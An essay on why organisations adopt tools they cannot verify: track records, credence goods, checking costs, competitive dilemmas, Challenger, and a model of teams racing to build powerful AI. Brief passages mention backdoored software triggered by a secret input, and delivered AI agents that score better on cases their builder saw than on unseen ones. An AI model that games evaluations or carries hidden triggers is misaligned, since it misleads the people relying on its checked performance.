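# Why organisations adopt powerful tools they cannot verify

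## What it means to verify a tool

Organisations do much of their work with tools that they did not make and have never examined. A bank encrypts payments with an outside supplier's software library, a hospital keeps patient records on a cloud company's computers, and many firms now let AI systems write some of the code they depend on. To verify such a tool is to gather evidence, independent of the supplier's word, that the tool or something it produces meets a stated requirement. Adopters, the organisations that decide to use a tool, often gather this evidence late or never. Sometimes they are negligent, but often the check would cost more than they can spend, the supplier keeps the necessary information secret, or no method of checking exists yet.

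### Verification, trust and track record

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *verification* in the words of the quality standard ISO 9000: "Confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled." For a buyer, objective evidence has to mean more than the seller's assurance. Verification also needs a specific requirement to check against. A tester can verify that an encryption library turns a published set of sample messages into the published results, but not that the library is "good". A tool can therefore pass every check and still fail its users if the requirements left out something they needed. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) cites the computer scientist Peter Neumann's point that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only where the requirements are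 sufficiently complete and can be evaluated accurately.

Trust is a belief, and people can hold it about a tool that does not deserve it. A tool's trustworthiness is how far it does what its users rely on it to do, whatever they believe. NIST counts a thing as trustworthy only once sufficient evidence supports the claim. That definition suits an engineer who has to sign off a system, but it is less useful for asking why organisations adopt tools they cannot verify. It would describe a sound tool and a flawed one the same way until someone examined them, and an organisation that adopts an unverified tool is betting that it is sound.

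The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that trust is sometimes justified even though the trusted party is not trustworthy. An example would be a firm that relied on a competent inspection which happened to miss a flaw. Using a tool also doesn't prove that an organisation trusts it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that where people cannot opt out, their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. A supplier whose largest customer insists on a particular cloud platform will use it whether or not it trusts the platform. O'Neill also wrote, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust."

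Few adopters have proofs for much of what they use, and they could not have them for everything. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. A company with several hundred software products is in much the same position, so it relies on other people's checks, which help only if they are good. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that the value of an audit depends on whether it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

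The most common substitute for verifying a tool is its track record, the history of its visible successes and failures in use. How much a track record is worth depends on how reliable the tool needs to be. If a tool fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, each independently of the rest, the chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence requires that chance to be below 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*p* uses without a failure. Three thousand runs without a failure are therefore decent evidence that a payroll program fails less than once in a thousand runs. For life-critical software, engineers have asked for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion per mission, which would take about three billion missions without a failure to show with the same confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh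 Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence, such as models of how reliability grows during testing or arguments from good engineering practice, could help establish such low probabilities. They found that combining the sources helped, but not enough to solve the problem.

The arithmetic also assumes that future uses resemble past ones and that every failure is visible. Neither assumption holds for security, because an attacker looks for the one input that nobody has tried and prefers to leave no trace. A software library with a backdoor for a spy may therefore have no recorded failures. NIST notes in a footnote that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation entitles them to declare an arbitrary system secure.

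### Checking the tool and checking its output

An adopter can examine the tool itself (its design, its source code or, for an AI model, its training) or check its outputs one at a time. Either may be possible without the other.

If a program finds the prime factors of large numbers, its user can quickly check that the factors multiply to the right number, even if the maker keeps the program's workings secret. A lottery machine is the opposite case. An inspector can open it, weigh the balls and watch them mix, but nobody can tell from one night's six numbers whether the draw was fair.

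The two kinds of check also differ in when they cost money. Examining a tool is a large one-time expense, and the result covers every later use as long as the tool does not change and the adopter runs the same copy the inspector saw. Examining outputs is a running cost that grows with use and depends on the kind of output. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call verification cheap where a reader can detect errors by inspection, by comparison with source material or by sampling, and costly where the reader needs expertise, context or professional judgement.

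AI systems that act over many steps push adopters towards checking outputs continually. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the same request can lead such a system through different steps to different results, so an output is correct or incorrect "on this run". One good result is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. A check of outputs is also only as good as the cases it includes. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that build other agents to a customer's requirement, measures this problem as the delivered agent's score on cases its builder saw minus its score on cases the builder never saw. A demonstration shows the customer the first score, but the second reflects how the agent will perform in use.

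### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

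*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of credence goods. With the first, buyers can tell how well things turned out but do not know what they needed. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw. With the second, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with tuna from boats that claim to spare dolphins. The paper studies the first kind and gives software as a prime example of it, but the second better fits an adopter who wants secure software and cannot see whether it is secure.

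Sellers do seem to use the advantage. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study of seven major surgical operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of them than a doctor or a doctor's relative. These figures are old and come from other trades, and doctors' families may differ from other people in more than medical knowledge. Still, the figures fit the theory's prediction that buyers who can judge the diagnosis are treated differently.

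Most real products mix the three kinds, because a buyer can judge some of their qualities and not others. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market for AI systems in this way. Good and bad systems sell at the same price, and some of the bad ones match the good ones on measured accuracy but perform worse on new cases. An accuracy label lets buyers avoid the systems that score badly, but not those that score well and generalise poorly.

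### Five tools compared

Coding agents are the newest of the five tools discussed below. A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes code at a programmer's request, for example by proposing the rest of a line, which the programmer accepts with a key press. A coding agent takes on a whole task. If someone reports that invoices show the wrong date, the agent searches the company's code for the cause, edits the files, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until it has a set of changes for a person to accept or reject. A language model chooses each step, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries it out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) dates the arrival of coding agents to February 2025 and suggests that firms that once needed a software vendor could ask a small internal team with agents to build what they use. The experienced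 programmers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) valued agents for speed, but 67 of those surveyed also named qualities they wanted in the software, above all correctness.

| Tool | What an adopter can check | Cost of checking | When a fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Any answer, by hand or on a second device | Seconds | At once, if anyone repeats the sum |
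| Compiler (translates programmers' code into machine instructions) | Test programs with known results; the source code, if open | Small for tests; very large for the full source | Crashes within minutes; a rare mistranslation after years; a planted flaw perhaps never |
| Encryption library (ready-made code for keeping data secret) | Published sample inputs and results; the source code, if open | Small for samples; scarce specialists for the rest | Garbled messages at once; weak secrecy when a researcher or a victim discovers it |
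| Cloud service (rented computing and storage) | Speed, outages, whether files come back intact | Small for these; few customers can inspect the supplier's buildings and staff | Outages at once; a leak after months or years, or never |
| Coding agent | Each change to the code, by reading and testing | Skilled working time, again for every change | Code that will not run, in seconds; a security hole perhaps after years |

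The calculator comes closest to a search good, since a buyer can try it in the shop. But nobody has checked one exhaustively by hand. An eight-digit machine can multiply about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, and checking one pair a second would take some 300 million years. People can still rely on calculators because they can easily check any answer that matters. A compiler is mostly an experience good, because programmers discover its ordinary faults by using it, though they may not discover a flaw that somebody has hidden on purpose.

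Adopters learn almost nothing about the encryption library's secrecy by using it, because a message arrives and decrypts normally whether or not a spy can read it. Secrecy is therefore a credence quality in the strict sense. Examining the source code might make up for this, but adopters cannot do so if the library is closed. Customers of a cloud service can judge some of its qualities through use. They notice an outage within minutes, but they have no direct way to see who looked at their files or whether the supplier erased what they deleted.

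Coding agents are harder to classify. Unlike the strength of an encryption library, an agent's output can in principle be checked line by line by a patient reader. But the adopter usually cannot examine the model's training, and the agent it tested last month may have changed since. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, and found that release after release passed its automated tests while the share of tasks the agent solved changed substantially. Changes to the harness can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. An adopter therefore has to keep checking the output, and those checks catch faults that appear quickly far more easily than faults that emerge slowly.

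### The argument in five premises

The argument that competition makes adoption outrun verification rests on these premises:

1. The benefits of a new tool show early, and its faults show late.
2. The adopter bears the cost of checking (time, money and delay) now, while part of the harm from a fault falls on other people. That part is the external harm.
3. Once rivals have adopted the tool, waiting to check it becomes costly.
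4. Use breeds dependence, which makes a later refusal expensive. At the extreme is lock-in, where leaving a tool costs more than staying even if a better one exists.
5. Adopters can leave the checking to an outside body and rely on its verdict, an arrangement known as third-party assessment, but those who earn their living by checking for others have reasons to pass what they see.

If all five hold, adoption outruns verification unless checking becomes cheap or skipping it becomes costly.

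## When one organisation gains by adopting without checking

A water company that supplies a whole city has no competitors, so it can examine an AI tool for preparing customers' bills for as long as it likes, or have someone read every bill before it goes out. Whether it does so depends only on the first two premises, that faults appear later than benefits and that the adopter pays for the checking while other people suffer part of the harm.

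### The checking rule

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss than it costs. For a tool that does one task after another, the adopter should check each output if

*d* × *p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that an output contains a fault, *H* is the harm a fault does to the adopter, *d* is the share of faults the check catches, and *c* is the cost of checking one output. The expected loss from an unchecked output is *p* × *H*. The rule leaves out the benefit of the task because the adopter receives it whether or not it checks, assuming it can cheaply fix any fault it catches.

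Suppose that each task brings the adopter 100, that 1 per cent of outputs contain a fault, and that a check costs 30 and catches 90 per cent of faults.

| Total harm of one fault | Part the adopter bears | Adopter's return per task, unchecked | Adopter's return per task, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | All | 80 | 68 |
| 5,000 | All | 50 | 65 |
| 5,000 | 40 per cent | 80 | 68 |

When a fault causes harm of 2,000, a user who doesn't check loses an average of 20 per task, which leaves 80. Checking reduces that loss to 2 but takes away another 30, which leaves 68. Checking becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds about 3,300, so it is worthwhile at 5,000.

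In the last row the fault still does 5,000 of harm, but customers bear 60 per cent of it, so the adopter's own accounts are the same as in the first row. Skipping the check gains the adopter 12 per task and costs other people 27. Checking would pay only if the adopter bore more than two-thirds of the harm. This is the economic case for liability rules that shift harm back to the adopter.

Delay has a similar effect. A business that discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year counts a harm of 5,000 in five years as about 3,100 today, which is below the tipping point. So even an adopter that will eventually pay for all the damage can do better, by its own reckoning, without the check. The manager who decides has even more reason to skip it if they expect to have changed jobs by then.

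### When skipping the check is the right choice

In the first row of the table, the adopter bears all the harm itself and still does better without checks. A regulator who forced it to check would cost it 12 per task and protect nobody. Much office work is like this. If an AI tool drafts the minutes of a meeting, the people who attended will read them and notice most of the mistakes, and the ones they miss seldom matter.

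Examining a tool before adopting it can also leave the adopter worse off, because the adopter goes without the tool in the meantime. Suppose that the examination takes six months, that the adopter has 1,000 tasks a month and no other way of doing them, and that a fault does 2,000 of harm. The wait costs 480,000 in lost returns. If the examination removed 90 per cent of the faults, it would save 18 per task, and the adopter would need more than two years to recover the cost of the delay alone.

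An adopter can also check only some outputs. The water company could send routine bills without checking them and have someone read each bill above a certain amount, because a mistake there would do more harm.

The rule uses averages, though, which suits an adopter that faces many small losses. A fault that could bankrupt the company deserves more caution than *p* × *H* suggests. The rule also requires a value for *p*, which the adopter usually doesn't know.

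### What a clean record proves

Most adopters estimate *p* from the tool's track record. By the earlier rule, ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* uses without a failure. So after *n* uses without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for *n* above 30, to fellow surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3 per cent.

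Under the bound and the checking rule, an adopter needs about 3*dH*/*c* uses without a fault before it can confidently stop checking. In the example above, that is 180 tasks for a harm of 2,000, 450 for a harm of 5,000 and 90,000 for a harm of a million. A few months of good experience may therefore be ample for a billing tool but very weak evidence for a tool whose rare failure would be a disaster.

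Always assuming the worst can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95 per cent bounds may backfire when people base decisions on them, and recommends using all the available information. After 150 tasks without a fault, the upper bound is 2 per cent, which would justify a check that costs 30 when a fault does 2,000 of harm. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the outset, the average estimate after those tasks is 1/152, or about 0.7 per cent, and at that rate the check prevents a loss of only 12.

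For the most dangerous uses, no practical period of testing is long enough to show that a system is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years. Such strict requirements can be justified because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, an aircraft system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

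Engineers can also fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but this may still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried it with data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent at the first bug to below 0.1 per cent at the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion goal, and finding the last would take some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones may hardly ever show. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

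They also worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect of software that has never failed. If it has run for a time *t*, the chance that it runs for a further time *s* without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). Ten years without failure therefore give even odds of another ten, and about one chance in eleven of another hundred. As an example of a product with an excellent record, they cited the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

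The argument has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if testers could run ten inputs a second, though someone would also have to check whether each answer was right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Most business tools also don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

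The assumption that future uses will resemble past ones also fails whenever a supplier updates the tool. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. Only another long run without failure restores full confidence. Strictly speaking, the adopter's *n* goes back to zero with each new version, and the supplier of a cloud service may change it without telling anyone. Moving a tool to a different job also makes the old record weaker evidence, since the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

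A good track record is even weaker evidence that a program has no deliberate faults. Suppose a saboteur has written a program to misbehave only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. Random inputs would hit that number about once in 18 billion billion tries, so the program could run perfectly for decades and then fail on the day the saboteur chose to send it.

### A game between users and developers

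Suppliers also respond to how closely their customers watch them. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between users and developers of AI systems. A developer makes either a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. A user decides whether to adopt the system and whether to pay to check what the developer did. Trust, in this model, means checking less often. Users copy other users who do well, but they do not compete with one another.

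In the paper's game, users have five strategies and play lasts ten rounds. The payoffs below are averages per round, calculated from the paper's formulas with one set of values from its simulations. A safe system gives its user 4, an unsafe one gives its user a net loss of 0.8, and a developer earns 4 from any system a user adopts. Making a system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1, and a check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5.

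| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit for tat: adopt at first, check every round, stop using an unsafe system | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Tit for tat, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
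| Tit for tat, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer loses a tit-for-tat user after one round, so it earns 0.39, while a safe developer earns 3.5. But once developers are safe, each user gets 4 by not checking and 3.5 by checking. If enough users stop checking, an unsafe developer again earns more than a safe one, at 3.9 against 3.5. With these values, and the rest of the users adopting blindly, developers have a reason to stay safe as long as at least about 12 per cent of users play tit for tat, but each user would rather leave the checking to others.

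Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes. In the first, developers make unsafe systems and nobody adopts them, which is stable if an unsafe system leaves its user worse off than no system. In the second, everyone adopts unsafe systems, which can last if the systems still benefit their users on balance and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety. In the third, desirable outcome, developers make safe systems and everyone adopts them, which is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The second outcome is closest to the case in the first row of the earlier table, where the adopter gains from a faulty tool and has no reason to give it up.

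If unsafe systems harm their users, universal refusal is stable even when the penalty is large enough to support the good outcome, so the result depends on where the population starts. This is one reason the cost of checking matters. Bashir and colleagues concluded that safe, widely used systems need both a penalty above the cost of safety and checks that cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally. Yet in some of their simulations, low-cost checks were enough to lead developers to choose safety with a penalty of only 0.1, far below the safety cost of 0.5. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

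In the model, a check always reveals whether the developer was safe, but real users of a closed encryption library cannot afford such a check. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, which would give users even less reason to check.

### Why people check less well as faults become rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, whereas the worked example assumed that a check catches 90 per cent of them however rare they are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. When half the displays contained a target, people missed 7 per cent of the targets. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and become less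 willing to report a target, although they can still tell displays with a target from those without one just as well.

People miss still rarer targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, reported on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

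These experiments used pictures, and the results may differ for people reading code or contracts. If the pattern carries over, it changes the checking rule considerably. When 1 per cent of outputs contain faults, a drop in the catch rate from 90 to 70 per cent raises the harm a fault must do to justify checking from about 3,300 to about 4,300. If the tool improves until only 0.1 per cent of its outputs contain faults, and the catch rate drops to 27 per cent, that threshold rises to about 110,000. It would be 33,000 if the checker still caught 90 per cent.

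Researchers have had mixed success in keeping people alert. Kunar and colleagues showed untrained volunteers 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer, and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers when most people missed 20 per cent. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. In earlier studies, forcing people to slow down had not helped. The evidence on using two searchers conflicts. Kunar and colleagues cite studies in which a second reader helped, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies tested, which included pairing searchers, improved detection. The successful remedy was to mix in bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done, and it also increased false alarms.

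Checkers also have other work to do. People who supervise an automated system often monitor it less closely than they should, a tendency known as automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that this happens when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A programmer who reviews an AI tool's code between pieces of their own work is in that position.

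Even when a check reveals a fault, an organisation can get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, an idea that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* traces to her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings, but NASA's engineers had known for years that they were eroding. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recorded that on the tenth shuttle flight, erosion reached a depth of 0.040 inches and extended over three inches of one seal.

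Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings from O-ring damage. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, they were convinced that they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements so that it could fly with minimal erosion. The engineers were still gathering evidence, but NASA had changed the requirement to fit their findings.

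Each safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was harmless. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. That record cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 12 per cent per flight (this figure comes from the exact calculation, because the 3/*n* formula is slightly off with so few trials). In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

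Vaughan did not blame the disaster on individual carelessness. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before every launch, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information. The agency also had to keep to a launch schedule and secure annual funding from Congress, and it would not stop for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a similar-sized piece and dismissed it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

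## How rivals' adoption changes the choice

Unlike the city's water company, most firms have competitors that may start using a new tool while the firms themselves are still checking it. According to the third premise, a firm then loses by waiting. Whether that loss is enough to make it skip the check depends on how many customers it would lose in the meantime and how much a fault would harm it.

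### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms share a market worth 10, and each can use the same AI tool to launch a new service. Checking the tool first costs 0.5 and, for simplicity, catches every fault. A firm that skips the check faces an expected loss of 2. If both firms make the same choice, they launch together and split the market equally. If only one skips the check, it launches sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for its rival.

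| Version of the game | Both check | Neither checks | A firm that skips, against a rival that checks | A firm that checks, against a rival that skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 each | 3 each | 6 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss of 4 instead of 2 | 4.5 each | 1 each | 4 | 1.5 |
| Skipping firm takes only 6 of the market, checking firm still 2 | 4.5 each | 3 each | 4 | 1.5 |

In the original version, a firm earns more by skipping the check, whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 4.5 if the rival checks, and 3 instead of 1.5 if the rival doesn't. Both firms therefore skip the check and earn 3, although each would have earned 4.5 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

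A firm with the market to itself checks whenever the expected loss exceeds 0.5, the cost of the check. With a rival, it checks only if the expected loss exceeds 3.5, because checking also means giving up 3 of the market. Competition changes the decision only for expected losses between 0.5 and 3.5. Skipping the check is sensible anyway when the loss is smaller, and checking is better when it is larger, as in the second row, even if the rival rushes ahead.

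If faults did 4 of harm but customers bore half of it, the firms would be back in the first row. Making the check less expensive would not help much. Even a free check would be worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeded 3, because most of the cost of checking comes from losing customers who won't wait. Shortening the check from six months to a day would help far more.

In the third row, the firm that rushes wins less, perhaps because some customers are wary of the new service and buy from neither firm. Checking is now better if the rival checks (4.5 against 4), but skipping is still better if the rival skips (3 against 1.5). Either choice is stable once both firms make it, so one pair of firms could settle into checking and an identical pair into skipping. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could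 catch a hare alone.

### When a firm can count on its rival

In a stag hunt, a firm's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will check. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the condition for companies that build AI systems, and it applies equally to companies that adopt them. A firm that thinks its rival will check with probability *p* should check too if

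*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

*a* is what the firm earns if both check, *b* what it earns if it alone checks, *c* what it earns if it alone skips, and *d* what it earns if neither checks. With the numbers in the third row, *p* has to exceed 75 per cent for the firm to check, so a firm that is only fairly sure that its rival will check will skip the check itself.

Askell and colleagues concluded from this inequality that firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from cooperating, lose less when the other side lets them down, gain less from letting the other side down, and do worse when nobody cooperates. For example, if a fine or a lost contract added 0.5 to the expected loss from skipping the check, the confidence a firm needs would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

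In the original game, trust alone doesn't get firms to check, because a firm earns more by skipping even when it is certain its rival will check. But rivals usually meet more than once. Suppose each firm checks until the other skips, and then never checks again. A firm that skips gains 1.5 once and loses 1.5 in every later round. Checking is then worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

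That arrangement works only if each firm can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues noted that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. They also warned that very rapid progress in AI could make the contest more like a single round, leaving little time to punish a firm that cut corners.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies. That would put drug companies in the second row of the table. Industries can also try to police themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful,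 perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

When competing firms fail to hold back together, everyone else often benefits. In a price war, the sellers would all be better off if none of them cut prices, but their customers benefit. Skipping checks is different because customers and bystanders may bear some of the losses.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's safety matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

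A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when capability matters less. If *μ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

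The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
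| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the team sets its safety at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

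The general pattern has exceptions. When capability matters less and enmity is low, making every team's capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters enough, because a weak team taking a gamble is then less likely to win.

These results don't contradict the argument that openness helps firms to cooperate, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to know more about each other's intentions and precautions. In the race model, the danger comes from knowing how far ahead or behind a rival is. A firm may therefore reassure its competitors by publishing its safety tests but alarm them by announcing that it is three months from launch.

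Most adoption does not fit the race model well. A retailer that is second to adopt an AI tool for customer service still has customers, and a rival's faulty tool does not ruin it. The model fits better when the first product takes most of the market and a failure would hurt everyone, as some people expect of advanced AI. Even then, it assumes that teams care only about the outcome of the race. Askell and colleagues also treated companies as driven solely by profit in much of their analysis, but they did not find this plausible and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

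### How careful users get drawn in

The rivals discussed so far have been few and aware of one another. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers a large population of people who use AI in their work. They can verify what the tool produces when it matters, or accept nearly everything and get more work done. Hila describes this as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits if the documents and code in circulation are reliable, but one person's checks add very little to that reliability.

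As more people delegate without checking, those who still check fall behind. For instance, a translator who checks every sentence of an AI draft may be unable to match the prices of those who don't. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in, where people who would rather verify stop doing so because the majority has stopped.

In Hila's formula, a user's return is the quality of the results divided by the effort of getting them, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who have made the same choice. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to judge the work.

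Suppose careful work has a quality of 9 and takes 3 units of effort, so its return is 3 units of quality per unit of effort. Delegated work takes 1 unit of effort and has a quality of 8 at first, so its return is 8. If its quality then drops to 5, its return is still higher than that of careful work, so nobody has a reason to go back. But whoever receives the work now gets a quality of 5 instead of the 9 they would have got from careful work.

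Hila's argument depends heavily on the assumption that quality falls, but Hila has no measurements of how far. In the formula, quality depends only on how many people delegate. But if the tools improve quickly, the quality of unchecked work could rise even as people lose the skill to judge it.

Hila describes two other stable outcomes. In one, a lasting minority of users keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the work, and they prevent the whole population from giving up on verification. In the other, organisations impose rules, such as requirements to disclose AI use and record where material came from, which change what each user gains by skipping the check. Small groups may not need formal rules. Hila expects that people in a start-up who all want the same good product can often agree on a standard by talking.

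### Copying without competing

Organisations may also adopt a tool without checking it because they take other organisations' adoption as evidence that it works. They can do this even if they have no competitors.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one, and B has 49. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, leaving only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end up at A, although the tips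 taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

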